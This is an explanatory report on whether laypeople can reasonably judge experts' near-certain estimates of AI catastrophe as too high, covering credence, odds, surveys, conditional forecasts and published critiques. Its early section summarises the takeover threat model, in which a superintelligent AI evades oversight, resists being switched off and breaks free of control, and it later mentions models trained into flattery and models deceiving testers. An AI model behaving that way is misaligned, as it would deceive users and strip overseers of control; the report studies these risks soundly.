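# Can a layperson reasonably judge that an expert's near-certainty of AI catastrophe is too high?

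## Who is nearly certain of AI catastrophe, and what their numbers mean

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is the probability a person assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Programmers and AI researchers used the term among themselves for years, partly as a dark joke. It spread after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, and Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, called it "suddenly mainstream". A few people who have studied AI risk for years put their P(doom) at 95% or more. Someone who has not read the arguments may feel that nobody could be so sure about something so new, but that feeling might be sound judgement or only unfamiliarity with the arguments.

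A teacher of calculus and statistics posted *I believe some AI doomers are overconfident* on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place. The post starts by admitting that its author has no qualifications on the subject. The teacher considers misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend) the largest existential threat and thinks the general public worries far too little about it. But the teacher also thinks anyone who puts the chance of doom above 50% over the next 50 or 100 years is overconfident, because the reasoning has many steps and each has at least a small chance of being wrong. The teacher could not predict what would happen if a hungry tiger came into a room with the teacher and three friends, and thinks a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, is much harder to predict than a tiger.

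One commenter objected that the author's suggested ways of avoiding doom were more speculative than the reasons for expecting it. The author replied with an analogy in which someone predicts that wolves released into an ecosystem will multiply and crush everything else. The reasons may be excellent: wolves are stronger than the other animals, they have a powerful drive to hunt, and their prey has never met them. But wolves might do horribly on hills without anyone knowing it. The author argued that a doubter doesn't have to identify such a weakness, because the complexity of the system is enough to rule out great confidence.

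The wolves reply takes the experts' reasons as given and is an objection only to how much confidence those reasons can support. A layperson can make that argument without checking any technical claims. This makes it attractive, but it is also a reason to be suspicious of it, since the argument would have worked just as well against a confident forecast that came true. The author also set the bar at 50%, but a person could think 95% is much too high and still find 60% reasonable.

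Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who says he is no expert on AI risk, has described how an outsider's objections can go wrong. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) sorts the arguments into layers: the objections that first come to mind, the standard replies, the answers to those replies, and so on. Gowers admits that until recently his own objections came from the first layer. He offered little else in a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, which was recorded in January 2025 but never released. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is the best known of the people who are nearly certain of catastrophe.

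Those people believe, roughly, that companies are building ever more capable AI by methods that do not let anyone choose, or reliably check, what aims a system ends up with. They think a system much more capable than people, with aims of its own, would have reason to gather resources, evade oversight and stop anyone from switching it off, and that humanity would not get a second attempt. Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* summarises the scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. A language model breaks free of human control before anyone realises, then uses up the earth's resources to power itself. Yudkowsky also doubts that people will solve the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI to have the aims its makers intend. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*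 (Kraus, 2025) quotes his remark, from a 2022 post that was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard".

### Credence, calibration and odds

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in rain tomorrow should think a ticket that pays £10 if it rains is worth about £3. In this report, p(doom) is a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, meaning that people lose control over their future for good. A p(doom) of 0.2 leaves a probability of 0.8 for all other futures combined, including some very bad ones.

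Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the predicted events happen. If she gives a hundred different events a 90% chance, she is well calibrated if about 90 of them happen and overconfident if only 70 do. A single forecast is not enough to show which she is. The usual remedy for a vague prediction is to set a deadline and wait, which Harford calls "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the prediction is that all humans will die.

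Odds are the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation. A credence of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, 90% is 9 to 1, and 99% is 99 to 1. Odds show differences between credences near 0% or 100% more clearly than percentages do. Going from 10% (1 to 9) to 90% multiplies the odds by 81. Going from 99% to 99.99% (9,999 to 1) multiplies them by 101, although the percentage rises by less than one point. Going from 0.01% to 1% also multiplies them by 101.

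This matters because of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a credence. New evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. So moving from 99% to 99.99% takes slightly stronger evidence than moving all the way from "very probably not" to "very probably", although people tend to quote those last decimal places most casually.

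### Attributed figures

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, usually has the highest figure on lists of experts' estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts his estimate at 99.9%, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) puts it at 99.99%. Other lists go as high as 99.999999%. These similar-looking percentages imply odds ranging from about a thousand to one to about a hundred million to one.

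The claim also varies between sources. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, the host introduces him as arguing for an "almost 100% chance" that AGI, artificial general intelligence, will eventually destroy human civilization. That claim has no deadline and is about what AGI does once it exists. Business Insider, reporting on the same interview, gave his estimate as 99.9% within the next hundred years, with the outcome depending on whether people can write highly complex software with zero bugs over that time.

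Yudkowsky's number is no firmer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists him at above 95%. The journalist Kevin Roose, in a profile excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, recalls Yudkowsky telling him at their first meeting that there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill Roose. A figure of 99.99% also circulates, and an AI safety researcher used it in an online argument about how far to trust Yudkowsky. The researcher reasoned that if doom from AI is 99.99% likely, work to stop a pandemic from ending humanity loses all but a ten-thousandth of its value, since people survive AI to benefit from it in only one world in 10,000. If p(doom) is below 50%, the same work keeps more than half its value.

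The calculation is right, but the researcher added that the figure was second-hand. People might have misremembered it, or Yudkowsky might have been giving a probability "excluding miracles". Another participant doubted that he held 99.99%, and the researcher counted that as evidence against the figure. A critic who attacks the 99.99% may be attacking a view nobody holds, since "above 95%" is about the most that anyone can safely attribute to him.

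Figures in the middle of the range have this problem too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, at 50%. But in 2022 Karnofsky wrote only that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover, in one specified near-term scenario, under 10% or over 90%. Someone seems to have taken the midpoint of those two numbers.

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 and warned of AI's dangers, is usually quoted as putting the risk at 10% to 20%. In 2024 he gave two estimates: above 50% as his own independent impression, and 10% to 20% after considering everything, including other people's opinions. This distinction could matter a great deal for estimates near 100%. One writer on LessWrong says he can't tell any concrete story in which superintelligence goes well, and that in this sense his p(doom) is 100%.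 He adds that the figure drops a lot once he allows for his own ignorance. A layperson who hears only "100%" will take it as his estimate with everything considered.

### What each number is a probability of

Axios notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. The same LessWrong writer has met people who think AI might kill 99.999% of humanity but expect it to keep a few thousand people alive for science, and who therefore give a p(doom) of about zero.

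Surveys at least come with the questions that were asked. The largest is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which in autumn 2023 surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Two newer surveys are much smaller or ask something different. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave estimates for publication. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute polled its standing panel, which includes AI experts, and published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The survey figures below are medians, meaning half the respondents gave a higher answer and half a lower one.

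| Who | Figure | Event | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute | 50% | doom | none given | superintelligence is created |
| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher, 2023 | about 50% | humanity irreversibly spoils its future | ten years after powerful AI | powerful AI is built |
| Summit attendees | 25% | extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | none |
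| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, quoted by Harford | above 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years from 2026 | none |
| Experts polled by the Forecasting Research Institute | 10% | AI-related deaths of over a tenth of humanity within five years | 2100 | rapid AI progress by 2030 |
| The same experts | 2% | the same | 2100 | slow AI progress by 2030 |
| Researchers polled by Grace and colleagues | 5% | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | none | none |
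| Yann LeCun, AI researcher, listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum* | below 0.01% | doom | none given | none given |

Almost every row is for a different question. The choice of event alone can change an estimate greatly. Christiano gave a 50% chance of an irreversibly spoiled future but only about 20% for human extinction. The summit's 25% is not strictly a p(doom), because the question did not mention AI. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from indirect routes, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilization.

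The published answers from the summit ranged from 5% to 95%, with a mean of 34%, and nine of the 59 people gave 70% or higher. The fact that nobody went above 95% is some evidence that near-certainty is unusual even among people worried enough to work on these risks. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because critics of the survey complained that the invitations favoured one circle within the field, and the most pessimistic circle is a different one.

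Who is asked can affect a survey's result more than anything else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares an audience at Harvard with the 1,321 researchers who had answered a nearly identical question in 2023. The researchers' median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, a gap that a minority with high figures would produce. Before the event began, the audience's median was between 40% and 60%. People who attend an event about extinction are not a random sample, and AI had also advanced a great deal in the two years between the surveys.

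The wording of the question seems to matter less among researchers. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the group behind the 2023 survey, reports that three of four versions of the extinction question produced a median of 5%, and the other produced 10%. These answers are now three years old, a long time in this field.

### "If anyone builds it" and "by 2100"

A conditional credence is how confident someone is that one thing will happen, supposing that another does. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional, so it leaves open how likely anyone is to build superintelligence. A person can consistently be nearly certain of a conditional like this and still think the catastrophe it describes is less likely than not. Suppose she is 95% sure that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, but gives only a 40% chance that anyone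 will build it that way before 2100. Her credence in doom by that route before 2100 is then 0.4 × 0.95, or 38%.

In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, put the unconditional probability of AI catastrophe at 20%. His inputs included a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better than even chance that the AI, or people using it, would then turn against humanity at scale. Those two inputs multiply to more than 25%, so he must have lowered his estimate for other reasons. The second input assumes that human-level AI already exists, so quoting it alone makes him sound far more pessimistic than he is.

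A low p(doom) can also be misleading. Some people report one because they expect humanity to see the danger and slow down in time, yet they may agree with Yudkowsky about what would happen if nobody slowed down.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave much higher probabilities of catastrophe when asked to assume rapid rather than slow AI progress up to 2030. The median expert put the probability of an AI catastrophe of the size in the table at 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050 if progress was slow, and at 1% and 5% if it was rapid. The 0.08% is tiny, but it covers only a few years in a world where AI remains an assistant to human workers. It is a much more modest claim than LeCun's figure, which has no deadline.

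Which doubts a layperson can raise against a 99% estimate depends on whether the estimate is conditional. A treaty, a technical dead end, or a war that wrecks the chip factories would each be a fair reason to doubt that "AI will kill everyone by 2100". None of them bears on the claim that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, because that claim assumes the superintelligence gets built. A layperson who rejects that claim has to doubt that building it would lead to everyone's death. The LessWrong teacher's "million things that could potentially go wrong" would support that doubt only if they included some that go wrong for the machine after it exists.

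## Criticising the conclusion and criticising how it was reached

A layperson who says that an expert's 99% is too high could mean any of these:

- AI will not cause a catastrophe.
- The evidence supports a lower number, perhaps 60%, whatever ends up happening.
- The expert got the number from a method that doesn't reliably produce good numbers.
- The expert is badly calibrated, and his numbers run high in general.

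A person can accept any one of these and reject the others. Suppose a man dreams that the airline will cancel his flight, and this makes him 99% sure that it will. That morning the pilots walk out without warning, and the airline cancels the flight. But his evidence supported a probability of perhaps 2%, and dreams are a hopeless way to forecast cancellations. His other forecasts, which don't rely on dreams, might be excellent.

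The claim that AI will not cause a catastrophe is the strongest on the list and the one a layperson needs least. Someone who puts the probability at 60% can think the expert's near-certainty is too high and still expect a catastrophe. "Overconfident" can mean any of the other three claims, and an argument can shift from one to another without anyone noticing.

### Why a single forecast has no calibration

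Calibration is a property of a forecaster's whole record. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against quoting p(doom), describes a superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events, who gives a ceasefire a 17% chance. Her record makes the number useful, but the forecast on its own is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated, because the ceasefire will either happen or not.

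The essay's next argument is that no outcome would show that a p(doom) of 30% was wrong, because the forecaster can point to the other 70% if AI goes well and to the 30% if it goes badly. This is true of 30%, but a single outcome can count heavily against a more extreme probability. Suppose one person gives catastrophe by 2100 a probability of 99.99%, another gives it 50%, and in 2100 everyone is fine. The second person had given survival a probability 5,000 times higher, so the outcome would be very strong evidence for the second person's picture of AI over the first's, although we would have to wait until 2100 to get it. It wouldn't show that the first person's forecasts are miscalibrated in general.

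### Two meanings of "confident"

A forecast can be confident in the sense of being far from 50%, so that 97% and 3% are equally confident. It can also be confident in the sense of being far from the prior, which is the credence it would be reasonable to have before looking at the evidence in the particular case. A participant in an online argument about AI risk illustrated the difference with a forecast that gives an obscure AI blogger a 55% chance of winning the 2028 US presidential election. That forecast is close to 50%, but it would be absurd to defend it as modest, because it is far above any reasonable prior.

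If a sensible starting probability that the blogger will win is one in ten million, reaching 55% takes evidence that multiplies the odds by about 12 million. Being 99.99% sure that the blogger will lose takes no further evidence, because the starting probability already justifies more confidence than that.

The starting point matters just as much for AI. To reach a p(doom) of 95%, someone who starts at 1% needs evidence that multiplies the odds by about 1,900, while someone who starts at 50% needs a factor of only 19. A person with a p(doom) of 3% looks very confident if the right starting point was 50%, but has hardly moved if it was 1%.

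It is hard to agree on a starting point because each side can easily find one that suits it, as Scott Alexander shows in his Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. One side says there have been about a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none of them killed everybody, so the chance is about 0%. The other side says that about a dozen times an intelligent species has given rise to a more intelligent successor, and each time the successor wiped out its predecessor, so the chance is about 100%. Alexander calls this "reference class tennis", a term borrowed from LessWrong. A layperson who calls 95% overconfident in this sense therefore has to argue about AI itself, by explaining why it is more like the printing press than like a new species.

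### What each criticism requires

A substantive criticism of a credence is that it is wrong given the evidence about AI. A procedural criticism is that someone reached it or holds it in an unreliable way, whatever the truth about AI.

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog made a substantive criticism in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argued that people who train an AI on human text and reward it for behaviour they like tend to get something they like, and that today's models are friendly. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that several models have behaved antisocially, and that one became a flatterer because its makers trained it on users' approval. He thinks existing models look friendly mostly because they are too weak to do real harm. To take a side, a reader has to know something about how training works and whether results from weak systems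 carry over to strong ones.

An outsider can criticise how an expert reached a conclusion without knowing computer science. They could notice, for example, that the expert ignores every counterargument, or treats the agreement of five close colleagues as five independent pieces of evidence. But they have to know how the expert actually reasons, which is often hard to find out. Harms complains that the reviewer knows next to nothing about the experiences and starting beliefs that led Yudkowsky and Soares to their pessimism. He has a point, because a reader of a book and some interviews learns the arguments the authors chose to publish, which may not be the ones that convinced them.

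Procedural criticism also doesn't give the critic a replacement number. If a broken thermometer reads 40°C, the patient may still have a fever. Someone who discards an expert's 99% goes back to whatever she would have believed without it. For many people that is a low number, but the flaw in the expert's method isn't evidence for it.

### Hard cases

The man who dreamt about his flight got the right answer from a bad method. In an essay, Cosmos Institute calls estimates like his "Gettier probability", after the philosopher Edmund Gettier, who described beliefs that are justified and true but true only by luck. Its example is a consulting firm that predicts a market will grow by 7.3% and happens to be correct. The method can still be criticised when the prediction comes true. If AI did kill everyone, a person who had been certain of it because of a film would still have reasoned badly.

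Good methods also give wrong answers. A well-calibrated forecaster's 90% forecasts still turn out wrong one time in ten. Alexander puts the risk of extinction from AI at 33%, so he expects that everyone will probably be fine and that people will tease him for having worried. He says, correctly, that this outcome wouldn't make his critics' arguments any better.

The hardest cases are criticisms that look procedural but assume something about AI. The calculus teacher complains that the argument for doom has many steps and each could fail, which looks like simple arithmetic. If each of five steps is 90% likely to hold, all five hold only 59% of the time, and at 80% each, about a third of the time. Bentham's Bulldog reached his own estimate this way, by listing five things that could prevent a catastrophe and estimating the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had failed.

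| What might prevent the catastrophe | Probability that it does | Probability of catastrophe that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training gives the AI acceptable aims | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods succeed | 70% | 8.1% |
| Near-disasters lead people to shut the AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI turns out to be unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

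Harms answers that this is the "multiple stage fallacy", a name Yudkowsky coined about ten years ago for three mistakes. People don't adjust the probabilities of later steps enough for what the earlier ones would have revealed. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also favour middling probabilities, so listing enough steps can make almost anything look improbable. Harms shows that the same method can also make catastrophe look likely. To survive a century of superintelligence, humanity has to survive each of the hundred years, and a reasonable-sounding 99% chance of surviving each year gives a 63% chance of catastrophe over the century.

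The reviewer anticipated this objection and said he had allowed for the failure of the earlier steps. The dispute is over whether he allowed enough. Suppose ordinary training fails because AI systems pick up aims that nobody can detect. Better methods would then be less likely to work, and people less likely to notice a near-disaster in time. If those two probabilities fall from 70% and 60% to 30% and 20%, the final figure rises from 2.6% to about 12%. Which set of numbers is right depends on why training would fail. So a layperson who objects that the argument has too many steps is making a claim about AI, namely that the steps can fail separately.

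### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a much fuller procedural case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They object to governments restricting people's freedom because of numbers that nobody can justify to those people, but not to people forecasting extinction as an academic exercise or to companies using the forecasts. They see three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic, and argue that all three fail for AI extinction.

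A forecaster can support an estimate with past cases, as an insurer does when estimating a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Statisticians call such a group of cases a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car insurance the choice may change the answer by only 20% or so. For AI, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that a trend line drawn through deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe current AI and not the future systems people worry about.

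A forecaster can also rely on an accepted theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have counted thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but those estimates don't show whether people could control such an AI.

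That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which others might trust because of a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade each other. The middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, and their written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might come up with. Their records on elections and wars don't help much, since skill at forecasting those may not transfer.

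Even with a track record on rare events, forecasters could exaggerate small risks indefinitely without anyone catching them. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything. One reports it honestly, and the other never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. With the usual scoring formulas, it would take between a hundred million and a trillion forecasts to be reasonably sure that the honest one would score better.

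This last argument is sound, but it doesn't protect people who are nearly certain of doom. A 99.99% credence in catastrophe is a 0.01% credence in survival, and a forecaster who regularly says 99.99% when the true probability is 99% will be badly wrong about once in a hundred forecasts. The logarithmic score, one of those formulas, penalises each such miss heavily. Near-certainty is easy to check on questions with answers, and the only reason it can't be scored here is that the question is about extinction.

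The other two premises give less reason to ignore the numbers than they seem to. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that stating beliefs as probabilities makes people accountable, because others can then track who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for progress on particular AI abilities but deny it for extinction. But someone who refuses to state a number still acts as though the risk were large or small, and is even harder to hold accountable.

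### When "unknowable" turns into "low"

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, briefly objected that the essay discusses biases that could push estimates up but none that could push them down. He also complained that it treats "p(doom) is unknowable" as though it were evidence that p(doom) is very low, and that it dismisses the possibility of arguing about AI itself.

Byrnes's evidence for the second complaint is a line near the end of the essay, which recommends policies that help "even if the risk is negligible". He asks why they shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. If nobody can know how high the risk is, a policy should have to pass both tests. One of the essay's readers noticed that Narayanan and Kapoor call existential risk unpredictable but also forecast that restricting AI development is likely to increase it.

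They answer the complaint about one-sided biases in a footnote. They say that they find the reasons for underestimation less persuasive, and that these are beside the point anyway, because whoever wants to restrict people's freedom has to justify the estimate behind the restriction. This is a respectable political view about who has the burden of proof, but it doesn't affect how likely a catastrophe is. Failing to justify a high estimate doesn't show that the estimate is too high.

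In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes a cruder version of the same mistake, the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", which is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it'll be fine. He accused the economist Tyler Cowen of it after Cowen wrote that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical technology and that society should go ahead with AI. Alexander asks what people would think if a hundred-mile-long alien starship were approaching Earth. Nobody has any record or theory of such visits, but few people would conclude that there was nothing to worry about.

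Byrnes's third complaint is the most important for a layperson. An argument can justify changing a probability estimate without giving an exact figure. If the inhabitants of a planet that no meteor had ever hit saw an object the size of the Moon coming straight at them, they would have no past cases to go on, but they should still be very worried because they know physics. The people who are nearly certain of AI catastrophe think they are in a similar position. They may be wrong, but showing that requires examining their arguments about AI.

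*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* makes a stronger version of the case that such forecasts are unreliable. It argues that even a forecaster with unlimited computing power and perfect logic couldn't settle on a number. New observations of an asteroid push everyone towards the same estimate wherever they started, but the essay argues that a theory predicting doom from AI and a theory predicting safety both fit everything seen so far, so the evidence barely changes the odds between them. Sometimes the same event even moves people's estimates further apart. If a new model finds a great many security flaws, one person may conclude that capabilities are outrunning control, while another may see a warning that will finally bring in regulation. The essay responds to the meteor example by arguing that everyone agrees how meteors work, whereas people disagree about the basic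 mechanisms of AI risk.

If this is right, it counts against estimates of 99% and 1% alike, and the essay says explicitly that estimates of utopia have the same problem. But the essay's mathematics assumes that both theories predict the same observations, which is itself a claim about AI that the mathematics can't establish. If the pessimists' theory makes it likelier that researchers will catch models deceiving them in tests, then each test favours one side or the other, at least a little.

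### If the number means nothing, it can't be too high

Cosmos Institute takes an even harder line. Its example of a good probability comes from John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to work out that about 36 in every 100 children born in the city died before they were six. Anyone could repeat his sums, and if he had doubled the figure, the records would have shown his mistake. The essay argues that there are no such records for checking a p(doom). It only has to be consistent with the speaker's other beliefs, so 95% and 50% are both permissible and no observation could settle which is right. Choosing a different reference class doesn't help, because someone first has to decide whether extinction by AI is a case of technology going wrong, of a species dying out, or of something else, and each choice gives a different number.

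A layperson who accepts the essay's argument can ignore p(doom)s altogether, but she can't also claim that 99% is too high. Calling it too high implies that a lower number would be better, and on the essay's view no number is better than any other.

The essay doesn't quite follow its own rule. It criticises the investor Marc Andreessen for a p(doom) of 0%, on the ground that nobody can rule out something whose conditions have never existed. That criticism is good and applies equally to 100%, but it implies that some credences are less reasonable than others even when no one can check them against records. Evidence can support one credence more strongly than another without fixing an exact figure, and a layperson's claim that 99% is too high requires only that.

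### The dispute over the 2025 book

Critics have challenged both the conclusion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book and how they reached it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) titled their paper *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a complaint about the reasoning, and they say that a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ought to be full of evidence. Bentham's Bulldog gave substantive reasons for his own estimate of 2.6%, and also said that Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty went well beyond what their arguments could support. His 2.6% covers only AI that turns on humanity. He adds about 8% for people using AI to cause a comparable disaster, and calls the resulting situation insane.

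Harms thinks the charge of overconfidence misreads the book, which argues for the claim in its title, not for being more than 90% sure of it. Harms says that attacking the authors for their confidence is an ad hominem that doesn't address their thesis.

He is right about the logic. What a superintelligence would do doesn't depend on how sure anyone is, and if a reviewer proved that the authors weren't justified in being 99% sure, the thesis could still have any lower probability, including 90%. But the reviewer is right that the confidence matters. The authors call their thesis "an easy call", and they want the world to stop building more capable AI until it has better methods. Anyone deciding whether to support that needs to know how likely the thesis is, and a title with no "probably" in it will give most readers the impression that it's close to certain. It's also fair to ask about the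 authors' reliability if readers are going to take their word for anything, as long as the question isn't used as an answer to the arguments.

Harms also accused the reviewer of overconfidence, since he is 97.4% sure that misaligned AI won't cause a catastrophe. Harms called this more extreme than the average expert's view. A commenter pointed out that the median in the big survey of AI researchers was 5%, only about twice the reviewer's 2.6%. Another brought up the blogger running for president and suggested that the reviewer had used "overconfident" to mean far from a sensible starting point. Harms agreed that this was a good point. The reviewer's estimate is very confident in the sense that it is far from 50%, but it is close to what most surveyed researchers think.

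They also disagreed about whether it would count against the book's claim if the book failed to convince. Harms said that weak evidence for a claim is a fault in the evidence and no reason to think the claim is false. One reader answered that if the leading experts write a whole book and their case still looks poor, the claim is less likely to be true. Harms replied that this follows only if a true claim would have had good evidence by now, and that his institute has always expected agreement to be difficult before superintelligence arrives.

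Harms is right about that, but if good evidence isn't available yet, a reader who starts from a low credence has no grounds for raising it to 95%.

Harms, a colleague of the book's authors, accepts something close to this. He thinks a non-expert who reads the book and comes away as pessimistic as its authors is making a mistake, because nobody should become extremely confident about a wild and controversial topic from a single book. But this doesn't show that the authors' own number is too high. They have spent years looking for solutions and failing to find them, which their readers know about only second-hand, and people with different evidence can reasonably hold different credences. It's fair to ask whether years of failed attempts justify 95%, but answering that takes some knowledge of what they tried.

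### A test that needs no knowledge of AI

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length on AI risk, wrote in 2023 that a coherent person's credence today has to equal the average of the credences she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks she is to hold each one. If she expected her credence to rise on average, she would already have reason to raise it.

In Carlsmith's example, someone is 80% sure that a future model will be frighteningly capable. Her p(doom) will be 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so her p(doom) now should be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%. If she says 10% today while knowing how she would react to such a model, she has contradicted herself. The rule applies to the average change, so she can still expect to move in one direction more often than the other. At 42%, she has an 80% chance of going up by 8 points and a 20% chance of going down by 32, which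 average to zero.

It follows that nobody should think it more than 10% likely that their credence in something will ever grow tenfold. A person who is 99% sure of doom has a 1% credence in survival, so she should think it at most 10% likely that her confidence in doom will ever fall to 90%. If she is 99.99% sure, she should think it at most 1% likely that her confidence will ever fall to 99%.

A layperson who knows nothing about AI may find an error in an expert's estimate by asking what the expert might learn in the next five years that would lower it, how likely that is, and how far the estimate would fall. Suppose an expert who puts the probability of catastrophe at 99% says there is a 20% chance that researchers will learn to read an AI's aims from its internal workings, and that this would bring him down to 80%. He should then already give survival a probability of at least 0.2 × 0.2,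 or 4%, so his estimate of catastrophe should be at most 96%.

The test works on optimists too. Carlsmith discusses a sceptic who put the risk at one in five million, and so would have to be 99.99% sure of never seeing evidence that raised it to one in 500. He also applied the test to himself. In 2021 he put the risk by 2070 at 5%, and soon afterwards he more than doubled it, a change he should have thought less than 50% likely. The test also applies to people who let evidence count in only one direction. Carlsmith once overheard someone say that he would accept observations as grounds for worry but only theoretical arguments as grounds for comfort. If alarming results would raise that person's estimate of the risk, then not seeing them has to lower it.

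But someone who is 99.99% sure of doom and expects to learn nothing that would change her mind passes the test. Some pessimists expect things to look fine until catastrophe strikes, and their credences can be coherent and still far too high. Failing the test isn't conclusive either. Carlsmith warns that people often make up these numbers on the spot, and that someone who discovers a mistake should correct it, even if a perfect reasoner would never have needed to. The correction may also be small, as with the expert in the example, who came down from 99% to 96%, which is still near-certainty.

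## Whether ignorance about AI rules out high confidence

In 2023 a LessWrong user asked how anyone could rationally be extremely sure about AI catastrophe, in either direction, when the study of AI alignment is "pre-paradigmatic". The word comes from Thomas Kuhn's account of how sciences develop, and it describes a field whose researchers don't yet share a basic theory. Many laypeople who hear an expert say 99% object in much the same way. Written out as premises, the objection is:

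1. AI and the society building it are extremely complex.
2. The science of what advanced AI will do is immature.
3. Forecasts about new technology often fail.
4. So nobody should be anywhere near 99% sure how AI will turn out.

Pessimists can accept the first three premises. But the conclusion also depends on the premise that people who can't predict how something will unfold can't be confident about how it will end. This premise is often true, but not always.

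### Unknown details, predictable outcomes

One reply to the LessWrong question gave the example of an airliner that has lost every control except the engine throttles. The pilots have no good theory of how to steer with throttles, so they can't predict how long the flight will last or where it will end. But they know that the plane will come down, and that very few of the ways it could do so are good.

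This shows that ignorance of the details doesn't always prevent confidence about the outcome. But it doesn't justify 99% confidence, because pilots aim for a safe landing. For example, after a missile hit a cargo plane over Baghdad in 2003, the crew landed it safely using only the throttles to control it.

In *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, Lauro Langosco (2023) distinguishes "default-success" activities, where accidents are rare, from "default-failure" activities, where they are the norm. Commercial flying is default-success, since a crash usually takes several failures at once. His default-failure examples are launching a rocket for its first test and securing a computer system against a competent attacker. If a security engineer thinks her company's system is almost certainly insecure, it would be strange to reassure her by saying that she doesn't completely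 understand it. He thinks AGI is like both the rocket and the computer system, because nobody has built AGI before and it might work against the people trying to control it.

Langosco also gives the real example of people who were about 90% sure in February 2020 that covid would be a disaster. They were right about that, though like everyone else they got the details wrong.

He thinks the effect of ignorance depends on what you are ignorant of. Nobody knows what the first AI to surpass human scientists will be like, and this makes him more pessimistic because a safety plan that assumes particular abilities will probably fail. He doubts that governments will delay large training runs for a decade or more, but he isn't sure, and the possibility makes him more optimistic than he would be if he knew they would do nothing.

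### Where the cap on confidence would be

Langosco has seen someone with a p(doom) of 0.5% make the complexity objection to someone at about 10% and, in another conversation, someone at 10% make it to someone at 90%. He says there's no particular reason why the objection should cap p(doom) at about 80% rather than at 1% or 0.1%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the risk at 25%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A layperson who thinks complexity rules out 99% but not 25% needs to say where the limit is and why.

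His point is clearer in terms of odds. Suppose we should start with a 0.1% chance that a new technology will cause human extinction. Raising that to 30% takes evidence that multiplies the odds by about 430, while going from 30% to 90% takes evidence that multiplies them by only another 21. So someone who accepts 30% already trusts arguments about AI a great deal, and doesn't need to trust them much more to reach 90%. But this defends an estimate of 90%, and Langosco says his own is no higher than that. Going from 90% to 99.9% takes evidence that multiplies the odds by another 111.

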